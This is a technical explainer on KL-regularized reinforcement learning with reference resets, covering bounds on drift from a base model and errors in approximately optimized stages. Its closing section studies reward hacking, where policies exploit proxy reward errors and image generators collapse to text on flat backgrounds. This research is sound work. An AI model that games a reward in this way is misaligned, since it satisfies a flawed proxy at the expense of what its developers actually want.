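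The ordinary standard deviation of r1 is the wrong value for σ. Under π1 it is 0.583, which would give a limit of 0.438 on the extra term, below the term's true value. The standard deviation describes typical rewards, but stage 2 can shift probability towards responses with unusually high rewards, so σ has to account for those as well.

At stage 3, the combined reward 2r replaces r1/β1 and has twice the range, so σ doubles. The extra term for stage 3 is at most 1.559, which raises the limit on total drift to 3.02. As the accumulated tilt grows, the same per-stage divergence allows a larger increase in total drift.

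The following table compares the limits so far, all for ideal stages.

| Information used | After 2 stages | After 3 stages | After 5 stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest log-ratio of each stage | 3.25 | 4.09 | 4.54 |
| Reward range, s²R²/8 | 2.00 | 4.50 | 12.50 |
| Reward range, sharpest version | 1.67 | 3.22 | 6.70 |
| Reward range and per-stage KL | 1.16 | 3.02 | 6.12 |
| True total drift | 0.92 | 2.49 | 4.22 |

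The per-stage divergences give the best limit in the early stages. By the fifth stage, the sum of each stage's largest log-ratio gives a better one, because under a repeated reward this sum can never exceed −log π0(S), which is also an upper bound on the total drift. The limits based on the reward range keep growing past this bound.

### Total variation and Hellinger distance

Another approach is to give up on limiting the KL divergence and use a true distance. The total variation distance,

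TV(P,Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|,

is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to any event. It lies between 0 and 1 and obeys the triangle inequality, because the absolute value does. (Van Erven and Harremoës leave out the factor of ½, so their values are twice as large.)

Pinsker's inequality connects it to the KL divergence:

TV(P,Q) ≤ √( KL(P‖Q)/2 ).

A developer can therefore convert each per-stage divergence into a limit on total variation and add up the results. In the running example, the first two stages give 0.249 and 0.376, for a total of 0.625. The true distance between π2 and π0 is 0.474, the fall in the probability of A from 0.900 to 0.426. The third stage adds 0.390, which brings the limit to 1.015. Total variation cannot exceed 1, so this limit rules nothing out, although the true distance between π3 and π0 is 0.766. Most of the gap between the limit and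 the true distance comes from Pinsker's inequality, because the true distances of the three stages add up to only 0.813.

If every response gets a test score between 0 and 1, the average score cannot change by more than the total variation distance, so a limit below 1 on that distance restricts how far the average can move. With the limit of 0.625 after two stages, any behaviour the base model showed 90% of the time must still occur at least 27.5% of the time.

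The Hellinger distance is the ordinary straight-line distance between the two lists of square-rooted probabilities:

H(P,Q) = √( Σ (√P(y) − √Q(y))² ).

The Hellinger distance H obeys the triangle inequality because it is a straight-line distance, and van Erven and Harremoës show that H² is at most the KL divergence. The sum of the square roots of the per-stage KL divergences is therefore an upper limit on the total Hellinger distance. After two stages this limit is 0.884, while the true distance is 0.568. After three stages the limit is 1.436, which is above the largest possible Hellinger distance, √2 ≈ 1.414.

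Neither limit implies a limit on total drift. If an event's probability rises from e^−1,000,000 to 0.016, the total variation distance is about 0.016, but the KL divergence is about 16,000. Total variation depends on the differences between probabilities, while the KL divergence depends on their ratios, which can be arbitrarily large even when the differences are small, if the original probability is small enough.

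A conversion is possible if no response has a base probability below some floor m. Van Erven and Harremoës show that the KL divergence is at most log(1 + χ²), where χ² is the sum of (P − Q)²/Q. This sum is at most 2TV²/m, so

KL(P‖Q) ≤ log( 1 + 2TV(P,Q)²/m ).

In the running example, m = 0.01 and a total variation of 0.625 gives a limit of 4.37, only slightly below the ceiling of 4.605. For a language model, m is the probability of the least likely response, which is so small that the limit is useless.

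### A weaker triangle inequality for Rényi divergences

Between the average log-ratio and the largest lies a whole range of measures. For an order α greater than 1, the Rényi divergence is

Dα(P‖Q) = (1/(α − 1)) log Σ P(y)^α Q(y)^(1−α).

The Rényi divergence of order α never decreases as α rises. It approaches the KL divergence as α falls to 1 and the largest log-ratio as α goes to infinity. Higher orders give more weight to responses whose probability has increased by a large factor.

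Rényi divergences of finite order do not obey the ordinary triangle inequality, but they obey a weaker one, which Mironov (2017), in *Rényi Differential Privacy*, states for any three distributions P, R and Q. For α > 1 and any p, q > 1 with 1/p + 1/q = 1,

Dα(P‖Q) ≤ ((α − 1/p)/(α − 1)) · D_{pα}(P‖R) + D_{q(α−1/p)}(R‖Q).

The proof factors P^α Q^(1−α) into a term involving P and R and a term involving R and Q. Hölder's inequality then bounds the sum of these products by a product of two sums. Taking logarithms and dividing by α − 1 gives the result.

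Both divergences on the right have a higher order than the one on the left. With α = p = q = 2, for example, limiting the order-2 divergence from the base model after two stages requires order 4 for the second stage and order 3 for the first:

D2(π2‖π0) ≤ 1.5 D4(π2‖π1) + D3(π1‖π0).

In the running example, the right-hand side is 1.5 × 1.021 + 0.658 ≈ 2.19, close to the true value of 2.08.

Letting α and p both approach 1 at a suitable rate gives a version for the KL divergence itself:

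KL(P‖Q) ≤ 2KL(P‖R) + D2(R‖Q).

For the first two stages this is 2 × 0.283 + 0.352 = 0.917, which equals the true drift. Equality holds because stage 2 repeats stage 1, so π2 is π1 tilted by log(π1/π0). For the third stage, the same inequality with the order-2 limit of 2.19 for the first two stages gives 2 × 0.304 + 2.19 ≈ 2.80, which is lower than any three-stage limit in the table.

Longer sequences require much higher orders. Mironov shows that each doubling of the number of stages halves the order and triples the limit. If the order-16 divergence of each of eight stages is at most ε, the order-2 divergence from the base model is at most 27ε. Estimating the order-16 divergence from samples is nearly as hard as finding the largest log-ratio, because a few very rare responses can determine most of its value.

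### Relaxed inequalities for Gaussians

Small KL divergences in two successive steps guarantee a small total divergence if the distributions are Gaussian, but not in general. Two papers give explicit limits on this total, both using the equation x − log x = 1 + t, which has a smaller solution w1(t) and a larger solution w2(t).

In 2021, Zhang and colleagues proved that if KL(N1‖N2) ≤ ε1 and KL(N2‖N3) ≤ ε2 for three Gaussians, then

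KL(N1‖N3) < ε1 + ε2 + ½[ (w2(2ε1) − 1)(w2(2ε2) − 1) + w2(2ε2)( √(2ε1) + √(2ε2/w1(2ε2)) )² ].

For small ε1 and ε2, the right-hand side is

3ε1 + 3ε2 + 2√(ε1ε2) + o(ε1) + o(ε2),

where the last two terms become negligible compared with ε1 and ε2.

In 2026, Xiao and colleagues found the exact maximum. If KL(N1‖N2) = Δ1 and KL(N2‖N3) = Δ2, then

KL(N1‖N3) ≤ ½[w2(2Δ1) − 1][w2(2Δ2) − 1] + Δ1 + Δ2.

For small divergences, this reduces to the approximate limit given earlier, (√ε1 + √ε2)². Two divergences of 0.1 allow a total of at most 0.498 under the new result and 1.54 under the old one, and neither limit depends on the number of dimensions. The maximum occurs when all three Gaussians have the same mean and, along a single direction, N1 is wider than N2 and N3 is narrower than N2.

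Xiao and colleagues note that reinforcement learning researchers had used the 2021 inequality to extend a safety guarantee from one step to several. When both divergences equal a small ε, the new result halves the bound on the total divergence, from about 8ε to 4ε.

The results do not carry over to a language model, because its distribution over responses is not Gaussian. A Gaussian's mean and covariance fix all of its probabilities, so one remote outcome cannot become much more likely unless the whole distribution shifts or widens, which increases the KL divergence. Fine-tuning a language model can raise the probability of a rare response while leaving the rest almost unchanged. In the rare-event counterexample, the per-stage divergences are 0.944 and 0.144. The 2026 formula would allow a total of at most 2.71, but the actual total is 9.67.

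### Measuring total drift directly

A developer who still has the base model can skip the bounds and estimate total drift by averaging log πn − log π0 over responses sampled from the final model. The main extra computation is running the base model once over each sampled response. This requires no intermediate checkpoints, rewards or assumption that the stages reached their optima. The samples must come from the same distribution that supplies log πn, so a developer who samples at a lower temperature or cuts off unlikely tokens has to compute log πn from the probabilities those settings produce.

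After five stages of the running example, a thousand samples would estimate the true drift of 4.22 with a standard error of about 0.04. The estimate is correct on average, but a set of samples can miss rare responses that account for most of the drift. In the counterexample, the event has a probability of 0.01 after stage 1 and accounts for nearly all of the divergence of 0.944. A set of a hundred samples misses the event 37% of the time, and the estimate is then −0.01. The sampled log-ratios are then all identical, so the error can't be detected from their spread.

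Even an exact value leaves room for large changes in rare behaviour. Suppose the base model gives a dangerous response once in a million samples. A total KL divergence of 1 is compatible with this rising to about 9.5%. Mironov gives a limit for higher orders,

P(A) ≤ ( exp(Dα(P‖Q)) · Q(A) )^((α−1)/α),

for any event A. If the order-2 divergence is 1, the dangerous response can rise to at most about 0.16%, and if the largest log-ratio is 1, to at most 2.7 in a million.

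Losing a behaviour also adds little to total drift, because total drift is an average over the final model's own responses. If a model loses a behaviour that the base model showed 5% of the time, and the probability of everything else rises by the same factor, it drifts by only 0.051. A developer can look for such losses by sampling from the base model and averaging log π0 − log πn, which estimates KL(π0‖πn). That average becomes very large if the final model has almost stopped giving responses that the base model gave regularly.

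Developers usually average over prompts too, which can hide large changes on a few of them. If total drift is 50 on 1% of prompts and zero on the rest, the average is 0.5. The average also excludes prompts that were not measured. A model fine-tuned on mathematics could drift little on everyday conversation and a lot on mathematics, or the reverse, so measuring only one could miss the larger drift on the other.

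## What happens when each stage is only approximately optimized?

The composition rule assumes that every stage reaches its exact optimum, which real stages rarely do. Developers stop training after a limited number of steps, the network may be unable to represent the target, and the samples may not include any of the best responses. A weaker form of the rule still holds in these cases, because part of the rule is arithmetic that doesn't depend on reaching the optimum.

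### Errors add up like rewards

For any sequence of checkpoints that give every response a positive probability, log(πn/π0) is still the sum of the log-ratios between successive checkpoints.

Let π*k be the ideal result of stage k, meaning the tilt of the actual previous checkpoint πk−1, and define the stage's error on a response as

ek(y) = log( πk(y) / π*k(y) ).

Each log-ratio in the sum then equals rk/βk + ek minus a constant, so

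πn(y) ∝ π0(y) exp( Σ rk(y)/βk + Σ ek(y) ).

The actual checkpoint is the one that exactly optimized stages would have produced with rewards rk + βk ek. Missing the optimum therefore has the same effect as using a slightly wrong reward, and the errors accumulate across stages as reward model errors do.

A stage can nearly maximize its objective and still have a large error on a rare response. By the shortfall identity, the shortfall in the objective divided by β equals KL(πk‖π*k), which is the average of ek over the responses of πk. Suppose the first stage of the running example (β = 1) gives C half its ideal probability, 3% instead of 6%. The divergence is only 0.010, but even if the next four stages are exact, C ends at 88% instead of 94%. If the first stage removes C altogether, the divergence is still only 0.063, but C's probability stays at zero in every later stage.

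### Where the errors come from

Undertrained stages do not simply deliver a weaker version of the intended tilt. Suppose each response has its own adjustable score, with probabilities proportional to exp(score). The gradient of the average reward with respect to the score of y is

π(y) ( r(y) − E[r] ).

A response's score therefore moves at a rate proportional to its current probability, but the ideal tilt depends only on its reward. At the start of the running example, the gradients for A, B and C are −0.099, 0.080 and 0.019. One step at learning rate 1 raises B's log-odds relative to A by 0.18 and C's by 0.12. A stage that stopped there would tilt the model as if B had a higher reward than C.

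The KL penalty has no effect on the first gradient step after a reset. It subtracts β log(π/πref) from the reward, and this term is zero when the policy equals the reference. If a developer resets the reference after every gradient step, the run is therefore the same as unpenalized training, whatever the value of β.

A limited network can make the same error in every stage. Suppose it cannot distinguish B from C and has to keep them at their original ratio of 9:1. In each stage, it does best by treating both as having their average reward, 1.1. After five stages at β = 1, it answers B 87% of the time and C 10% of the time, and its average reward can never exceed 1.1. The log-odds of C against B fall short of the exact optimum by 1 more in each stage, for a total of 5.

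Sampling causes errors when the best responses are missing from the training data. Shu and colleagues calculate the smallest possible loss when a policy can only give responses from the stored set S_N. It is

β log( 1 / π*(S_N) ),

and the ideal policy conditioned on S_N attains it. If C is missing from the first stage's samples, the loss is the same 0.063 as when the stage removes C. A neural network would probably leave C some probability, because training on one response also changes others, but this formula cannot tell us how much.

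### How the best response can disappear while reward rises

Huang and colleagues study how these errors arise even when the gradient is exact. They track the response coverage Cπ of each successive policy π, which is the expected number of samples needed to see a best response, averaged over prompts. Lower values are better. The base model's coverage, Cbase, is 100 in the running example.

Gradient ascent on the average reward, known as REINFORCE, can make coverage much worse while the average reward rises at every step. The running example shows a mild case. With no penalty and very small steps, C rises from 1% to about 2.3%, then falls to about 1.5% as B rises to 95% and the average reward reaches about 0.98. An ideal tilt with the same average reward would give A, B and C roughly a third each, and its KL divergence from the base model would be 1.2 instead of 2.1.

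Huang and colleagues construct a case where the problem becomes severe, for a target accuracy ε of at most 1/64. The best response has reward 1 and base probability 1/6, so sampling from the base model takes only six draws on average to find it. The second-best response has reward 1 − 3ε and base probability 1/3. The remaining half of the probability is spread evenly over about 1/ε responses with reward 0.

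At first, the rewards of both good responses exceed the average by nearly the same amount. The second-best response is twice as likely as the best, so its score rises faster, and it gains most of the probability that the bad responses lose. Each bad response is rare, so its score falls slowly, and the imbalance lasts a long time. The average reward keeps rising because the second-best response is far better than the ones it displaces.

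Huang and colleagues prove that if the policy gets within ε of the maximum reward and stays there, it must first pass through a policy with coverage

Cπ > (1/7) exp( 1/(4√ε) ).

With learning rate α ≤ 1/5, reaching the target and staying there takes at least exp(1/(4√ε))/(630α√ε) steps. For ε = 0.0001 and α = 0.2, the probability of the best response falls from one in six to less than one in ten billion, and training takes at least 57 billion steps. Recovery is slow because the score of the best response rises at a rate proportional to its probability p. As a result, p grows at a rate proportional to p², and the recovery time is roughly proportional to 1/p.

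A KL penalty toward the base model does not prevent this coverage collapse. In this case, the ideal policy is within ε of the maximum reward only if β is at most 3ε/log 4, or about 0.0002 when ε = 0.0001. The penalty adds β log(π0/π) to the reward for a response that has become rarer, so even a ten-thousandfold fall in probability adds only about 0.002. A stronger penalty would protect the best response, but the reward at its optimum would be more than ε below the maximum.

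The worst case exaggerates the practical harm in one respect, because a policy stuck on the second-best response loses only 3ε of reward, or 0.0003 in the numerical example. Huang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a wider gap. Their best response has reward 1 and base probability 1/16, the second-best has reward 0.8 and base probability 1/3, and a hundred others have reward 0. The reward also plateaus for a long time in this example, and training with a fixed reference takes 7,364 steps to reach 0.99.

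Sampling caused a similar failure in an earlier experiment. In *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, Hsu, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2020) tested PPO on a task with 100 actions. One action had an average reward of 1, half had a reward of 0, and the rest had rewards around 0.5. PPO with clipping got stuck on the mediocre actions in about half of the runs. With a learning rate 100 times smaller, it still failed in 15% of runs, while PPO with a penalty on KL(π‖πold), where πold is the previous policy, succeeded in all 20. When a batch does not contain the best action, clipping still lets the mediocre ones gain probability, which makes the best action less likely to appear in the next batch.

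### A guarantee for approximate stages

With exact stages and resets, the best responses never become less likely. The earlier bound on the reward shortfall after t stages, with η = 1/β, is

shortfall ≤ log(Cbase) / (ηt).

Huang and colleagues extend this to approximate stages in a framework they call Approximate Policy Mirror Descent (APMD). Each stage resets the reference to the latest checkpoint and then uses any training method to get close to the ideal tilt. Suppose there are T stages and each satisfies

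KL(πk‖π*k) ≤ 1 / ( 64 Cbase T² log(eT) ),

where the divergence is an average over prompts. The final shortfall is then at most log(2Cbase)/(ηT), almost the same as for exact stages. In addition, for a share of prompts of at least 1 − 1/(2√log(eT)), every checkpoint gives a best response at least half as often as the base model did. That share is 69% for five stages and 79% for a hundred, so the guarantee leaves room for coverage to collapse on a sizeable minority of prompts.

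The coverage part follows from the Hellinger distance. An ideal stage never lowers the probability of the best responses S. The actual policy lies within Hellinger distance √KL(πk‖π*k) of the ideal one, so

√πk(S) ≥ √πk−1(S) − √KL(πk‖π*k).

The losses add up over the stages. In the running example, √π0(S) is 0.1. For C to keep at least half its original probability, the square roots of the five divergences must add up to at most 0.029, which allows each stage a divergence of about 0.00003. The theorem requires 0.0000024 because its guarantee also covers the reward and applies to many prompts at once.

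Some strictness like this is unavoidable with this measure of error. If a stage removes a response whose ideal probability is a small number p, the divergence is only about p, so a tolerance that protects a rare response has to be smaller than that response's probability. Developers would also struggle to check whether they had met the tolerance, because the shortfall in a stage's objective depends on log Z, which they cannot compute exactly. The theorem is more useful for understanding how errors spread than for testing real training runs.

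In the more general bound behind the theorem, the main error term weights the divergence of stage k by 1/k, so errors in early stages count most. This makes sense because the best responses are usually rarest in those stages.

### Why a strong penalty makes each stage easier

Resetting the reference lets β stay large, whereas a fixed reference would need β of order ε. A large β keeps each stage's target close to its starting point, and the difficulty of a stage depends on that distance.

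For a policy with adjustable scores, Huang and colleagues show that a stage's objective falls short of its optimum by at most half the largest ratio π*(y)/π(y) times a measure of the remaining gradient. A small gradient therefore means that the stage is nearly finished if the largest ratio is small, but if the ratio is huge, the gradient can be small even far from the optimum, as on the plateau of a collapsed policy. In the running example, a single stage at β = 0.2 starts with a largest ratio of 94, because its target raises the probability of C from 1% to 94%. Five exact stages at β = 1 reach the same policy, but none starts with a ratio above 6.1.

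The theorem on approximate stages applies to any network and training method, but it does not show that training can meet the tolerance. To prove that it can, Huang and colleagues assume softmax-linear policies, in which each response has a fixed list of d numerical features, its score is a weighted sum of them, and training changes only the weights. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of the same features. An ideal stage then adds the reward's weights, divided by β, to the policy's weights, so every target is a policy the model can represent. The network that could not distinguish B from C violates the assumption about the reward, because B and C have the same features but different rewards.

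Under these assumptions, PPO without clipping, but with a KL penalty and resets, needs a number of gradient steps of order

Cbase B³/ε³,

ignoring logarithmic factors, where B is the largest feature length times the length of the reward's weight vector. The number of samples has a further factor of about d. The penalty strength is β = B. The squared loss on pairs of responses achieves the same rate in steps, and the Kimi-style loss a slightly worse one because of its bias.

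These rates are polynomial in 1/ε, while the lower bound for a fixed reference is exponential in 1/√ε, so the lower bound is larger than 1/ε³ only at high accuracy. At ε = 0.0001, 1/ε³ is 10^12, more than the lower bound of 57 billion steps. At ε = 0.00001, 1/ε³ is 10^15, but the lower bound exceeds 10^34 steps.

For general policies, Huang and colleagues bound the number of samples needed when the stages also use clipping. They assume that the model can represent every target and that each stage solves its clipped objective accurately, but they leave open how many gradient steps that accuracy requires. The theory also treats a response as a single choice, while real responses are sequences of tokens. The probability ratio for a whole sequence can be very large even when each token's probability changes little.

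### Fresh samples from a better policy

Resets also help a stage find good responses if the developer draws new samples from each checkpoint. As described earlier for a pass/fail reward, Shu and colleagues prove an advantage to dividing a fixed number of samples among successive policies. This advantage also holds for other rewards if the stages are exact, the initial probability of a useful response is above zero and below one, and every useful response outscores every other response by at least some margin γ. Each stage then multiplies the odds of a useful response by at least exp(γ/β).

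When stages are only approximately optimized, Shu and colleagues obtain a lower bound on each round's success probability by taking the ideal probability and subtracting the total variation distance between the actual sampler and the ideal one, which comes from a path where every stage is exact. In the earlier pass/fail example with an initial success rate of 1% and β = 0.5, the ideal success rate in the second round is 6.9%, so a distance of 0.07 is enough to cancel the whole guaranteed gain, since all the lost probability could come from correct answers. A small error in one stage can also become a large distance later. In the running example, removing C in stage 1 creates a distance of 0.06, which four further stages, all exact, increase to 0.94.

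Smaller tilts also make better use of the samples a stage collects. When a developer weights samples from the reference by exp(r/β)/Z, a few large weights can dominate, and the effective sample size of N samples is only about N divided by the average squared weight. In the pass/fail example, the formula of Shu and colleagues gives an average squared weight of 94 for one stage at β = 0.125, so a hundred samples have an effective sample size of about one. Four stages at β = 0.5 lead to the same 96.8% success rate, but the average squared weight never exceeds 2.3, so a hundred samples have an effective sample size of at least 44 in every stage.

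To account for the remaining error, Shu and colleagues pick a comparison policy π†, such as one that always gives a best response. For stage k they define its drift as

δk = KL(π†‖πk) − KL(π†‖π*k).

This is minus the average of ek under π†, or how far the stage fell short on the responses that the comparison policy gives. Over K stages, the average reward of π† exceeds that of the checkpoints π0 to πK−1 by at most

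(β/K) KL(π†‖π0) + R²/(8β) + (β/K)(δ1 + ... + δK),

where R is the range of the rewards and the gap is an average over those checkpoints. In the running example with five exact stages, the bound is 1.42 and the true gap is 1.09. The middle term does not shrink as K grows, so a tighter limit also requires a larger β. The bound of Huang and colleagues has no such term.

KL(πk‖π*k) averages ek over the trained model's responses, whereas the drift averages it over the responses the model should give. A missing response therefore barely affects the KL divergence but can greatly increase the drift. If π† puts all its probability on C, halving C's probability in one stage produces a drift of 0.69 and a KL divergence of 0.010. Removing C makes the drift infinite.

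Shu and colleagues bound the drift in terms of errors from four sources: the limits of the network, the finite sample of prompts and responses, the estimate of Z, and incomplete optimization. Longer training on the same data reduces only the last. The bound holds only if the trained policy is already close to its target, with no probability ratio far from one, so it doesn't apply to a stage that ends far from its target.

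### The same ideal endpoint, different training runs

The illustrative run with 102 responses shows how much the route matters. With the base model as a fixed reference, Huang and colleagues used β ≈ 0.042, the strongest penalty whose optimum meets the target with a small margin. With resets, they used β ≈ 1.28, a penalty about 30 times as strong. Both runs used exact gradients and the same learning rate.

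| Reference | Gradient steps to reach a reward of 0.99 |
|---|---|
| Fixed at the base model | 7,364 |
| Reset every 100 steps | 2,911 |
| Reset every 10 steps | 520 |

The composition rule predicts the result for a hundred steps per stage well. A reward of 0.99 requires an accumulated tilt of about 23.1, which takes 29.6 ideal stages at this β. The run reached that reward shortly after its 29th reset, so a hundred steps were nearly enough to finish each stage. With ten steps per stage, it took 52 stages, whose ideal tilt would have been 40.6. Those stages therefore produced a little over half of their ideal tilt, but each used a tenth of the steps. Ten was the fastest of the five settings tested, which ranged from one step per stage to a hundred. With one step per stage, the penalty would have had no effect.

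Language model developers commonly take one to four gradient steps on each batch, according to Huang and colleagues, who suggest that each stage should instead come reasonably close to its target. Their toy run suggests that a stage need not get very close, but the run used one prompt and had no sampling noise, so the best number of steps for a language model could be quite different.

Thirty stages at β ≈ 1.28 have the same ideal endpoint as one stage at β ≈ 0.043. Training longer with the fixed reference brings the policy closer to that endpoint, while training longer with resets keeps moving the target past it. By the end of the 10,000-step run with a reset every 100 steps, the intended accumulated tilt was 78, more than three times the tilt required for a reward of 0.99.

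## What have experiments with reference resets found, and do resets worsen reward hacking?

A proxy reward is the reward the developer wants plus an error:

r(y) = r*(y) + u(y),

where r* is the true reward and u is the proxy's error. As noted earlier, repeating the same proxy in every stage multiplies its error along with its signal.

Suppose that response C in the running example contains invented facts and the reward model overrates it. The proxy still gives A, B and C rewards of 0, 1 and 2, but their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. With β = 1 and a reset after every stage, the averages are:

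| Completed stages | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.110 | 0.080 |
| 1 | 0.322 | 0.140 |
| 2 | 0.832 | 0.056 |
| 3 | 1.465 | −0.330 |
| 4 | 1.812 | −0.699 |
| 5 | 1.935 | −0.882 |

The proxy reward rises at every stage, while the true reward peaks at an accumulated tilt of about 1.2 and then falls. As the tilt grows, the average true reward changes at a rate of

Cov(r*, r) = Var(r*) + Cov(r*, u),

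with both terms taken under the current policy. Under the base model the two terms are 0.094 and −0.032, so early training helps. After two stages they are 0.570 and −0.820, because C is now common enough for its error to dominate.

A single stage at β = 0.2 ends at the same true reward of −0.882, so in the ideal case the accumulated tilt causes the damage, not the resets themselves. Whether resets worsen reward hacking depends on what they are compared with. Adding resets without changing β moves the model further along the curve with every stage, and eventually past the peak. At an equal accumulated tilt, resets and a weaker fixed penalty should do equally well.

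Using a new proxy at each stage can change this. Suppose one response has a true reward of 1 and another 0, and each proxy adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation 1 to each response's reward. A single proxy scores the worse response higher 24% of the time, and reusing it at every stage doesn't change that figure. With four independent proxies, one per stage, the combined tilt favours the worse response only 8% of the time. If the errors of any two proxies on the same response have a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 19% for four proxies and never falls below 16%, however many are used.

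### A test at matched tilt

The most direct experiment comes from Ackermann and colleagues, who trained models to summarize Reddit posts. They used a reward model with 8 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward. They labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries with it, trained a smaller proxy reward model on those labels, and trained the policy using only the proxy. The gold model is itself learned, so the experiment measures how highly a stronger reward model scores the policy's summaries, and those scores may differ from people's preferences.

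They compared resets at β = 0.3 with a fixed reference at β = 0.06. The proxy rewards were roughly equal at step 1,200, as the composition rule predicts, but the gold reward was clearly higher with resets.

By then the run with resets had completed six stages, one more than an exact match requires, but this probably doesn't explain the result. The fixed penalty that matches six stages is 0.05, which was among the values from 0.03 to 0.08 that Ackermann and colleagues tried for this model, Pythia 1B. They also plotted gold reward against KL divergence from the initial model, and no fixed penalty matched the runs with resets. This comparison accounts for total drift, so the advantage of resets doesn't come only from moving further from the initial model.

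After tuning β separately for each method, they measured how often the gold model preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary:

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets raised win rates by 8 to 16 percentage points on three models and made no real difference on the fourth, which already had the highest score with a fixed reference. The win rates have no error ranges, but the three gains are large.

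Longer stages gave a better exchange between gold reward and drift. The authors settled on 200 steps per reset because 400 was too expensive.

### Why the outcome differs from the ideal prediction

Ackermann and colleagues also tested the β/k schedule, which has the same ideal policies as resets but keeps the base model as the reference. It did notably better than a constant β but worse than resets. This is more puzzling than it looks. If stage k − 1 ended exactly at its ideal policy, then log πk−1 equals log π0 + (k − 1)r/β minus a constant. Substituting this into the objective with resets gives

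E[r] − β KL(π‖πk−1) = k ( E[r] − (β/k) KL(π‖π0) ) + constant.

The two procedures therefore have the same objective up to a factor of k, as well as the same optimum. The factor makes the gradients k times larger with resets, but the experiments used Adam, which rescales gradients, so most of that difference should cancel. With exact stages, the two runs should look nearly alike.

One explanation is that the stages were not solved exactly. Each reset makes the trained checkpoint the new reference, including its errors. By the earlier result on approximate stages, those errors act like an extra reward in every later stage. If the network learns broad improvements easily and narrow exploits of the reward model slowly, this extra reward counts against the exploits. The β/k schedule lacks this extra reward because its objective contains only the proxy reward and the base model. The paper's explanation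 is similar. It says the penalty keeps the policy close to a region, found in the previous stage, where the reward model is accurate.

How they implemented the penalty may also contribute. They put the KL estimate in the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward, so its gradient doesn't match the gradient of the KL penalty in the formula. The two procedures would therefore differ even if each stage were optimized exactly. Repeating the comparison with the penalty in the reward would show how much this matters.

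Ackermann and colleagues favour an explanation based on flatness. A maximum is flat if small changes to the network's parameters barely lower the reward. They argue that at a sharp maximum, two similar responses often get very different proxy rewards. If the true reward changes gradually between similar responses, at least some of those proxy rewards must be wrong. Training that ends in flat regions should therefore avoid many of the proxy's errors.

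In a Pythia 1B run, the size of the gradient jumped after each reset while the reward rose quickly. Once the reward had levelled off, the gradient shrank, and both the sharpness of the maximum and the proxy's error on the policy's current outputs fell. This would explain why long stages help, since the policy needs time to settle after the reward has stopped improving. Resets did not bring the proxy's error below its initial level, but strong gradient regularization (a direct penalty on the size of the gradient) did in another experiment.

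The proof of this argument assumes continuous actions with bell-curve noise and a smooth reward, whereas a language model chooses among discrete tokens. The true reward may not be smooth, since changing a single digit can make a correct mathematical answer wrong. The authors also acknowledge that a proxy could be flat in a region where it is wrong, so favouring flatness could cause reward hacking. The evidence shows that flatness and proxy accuracy were correlated, but it doesn't establish that resets work by making the maximum flatter.

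### Weaker results on general instructions

The advantage did not appear on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the training preferences and judged the results. Ackermann and colleagues again tuned each method and stopped each run early, based on its win rate during training.

| Model | No penalty | Fixed reference | With resets | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
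| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

Resetting the reference did about as well as keeping it fixed on the two smaller models and 3.6 points worse on the largest. The runs may have been too short to test resets fully. The 0.5B and 3B models trained for at most 500 steps, so the usual interval of 200 steps would have allowed only two resets, or fewer if the run stopped early.

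For the 1.5B model, the whole process was run three times, each time with a new supervised model and reward model. The win rates were 25.1%, 27.6% and 38.5% with a fixed reference, and 22.3%, 27.1% and 42.4% with resets. Resets did better only in the third run, which appears to have had the most accurate reward model. We would expect this if resets amplify both the strengths and the flaws of the reward model, but three runs are too few to be sure.

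Gradient regularization, which replaced the KL penalty here, gave the best result for all three model sizes. This supports the idea that flatness is useful, but it also means that developers may not need resets to get the benefit of flat maxima. These AlpacaFarm results are win rates, which don't measure how far each policy moved from its starting point.

### A moving reference in image models

Zhu and colleagues report less favourable results with image generators. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with two automatic rewards, one for including the requested objects and one for rendering requested text legibly. Their reference gradually follows the current model. At each update, the new reference weights are η times the old ones plus 1 − η times the current model's.

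If this averaging applied to log-probabilities instead of weights, an ideal stage followed by one update would add (1 − η)/β to the reference's accumulated tilt, compared with 1/β for a full reset, so a smaller η would make the tilt grow faster. In the text-rendering experiment, a fast-moving reference raised the reward sooner, but the divergence from the pretrained model became large and unstable. The images collapsed to plain text on flat backgrounds, which scored well on the reward but did not match the rest of the prompt.

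This is clear reward hacking, and measurements of divergence from the pretrained model showed that it came with large drift. But the experiment compared a fast reference with a slow one and had no fixed-reference run. At the same β, the faster reference accumulates more tilt in the same number of steps, so the theory predicts more hacking even if resets cause no harm of their own. A fixed-reference run with a much weaker penalty might have collapsed in the same way. To separate the effect of resets from the effect of greater tilt, the experiment would have to compare the images at equal reward or equal divergence from the pretrained model.

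To limit the drift, Zhu and colleagues added a second penalty toward the pretrained model. Strengthening it slowed training and generally gave better-looking images. They also scaled this penalty by each image's reward, making it weak for low-scoring images and strong for high-scoring ones. This recovered some of the speed with little loss of quality. Adding the scaled penalty to DiffusionNFT, an earlier method with a moving reference, also reduced reward hacking.

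However, reduced drift may not account for all the improvement from the second penalty. The penalty pulls the model toward the pretrained model run with classifier-free guidance, a technique that strengthens the effect of the prompt and usually improves the images. The fine-tuned model generates its training images without guidance, so the penalty also trains it to imitate guided images. Results for another method, AWM, suggest that guidance itself has a large effect. In the text-rendering task, AWM scored −0.64 without guidance and 0.96 with it on ImageReward, a separate measure of human preference. The original model scored 0.87.

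The settings for the two main experiments also suggest that a moving reference need not lead to hacking. In the text-rendering run, η rose from 0.25 to 0.999 within about 150 of the 720 training steps, after which each update moved the reference only 0.1% of the way to the current model. In the object run, η never exceeded 0.5, so each update moved the reference at least halfway. With the second penalty, the object score in that run still rose from 0.63 to 0.93 and ImageReward from 0.87 to 0.98. A fast-moving reference was therefore compatible with good images in this case, although the object reward may be harder to exploit.

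### Updating the reference with a fixed set of preferences

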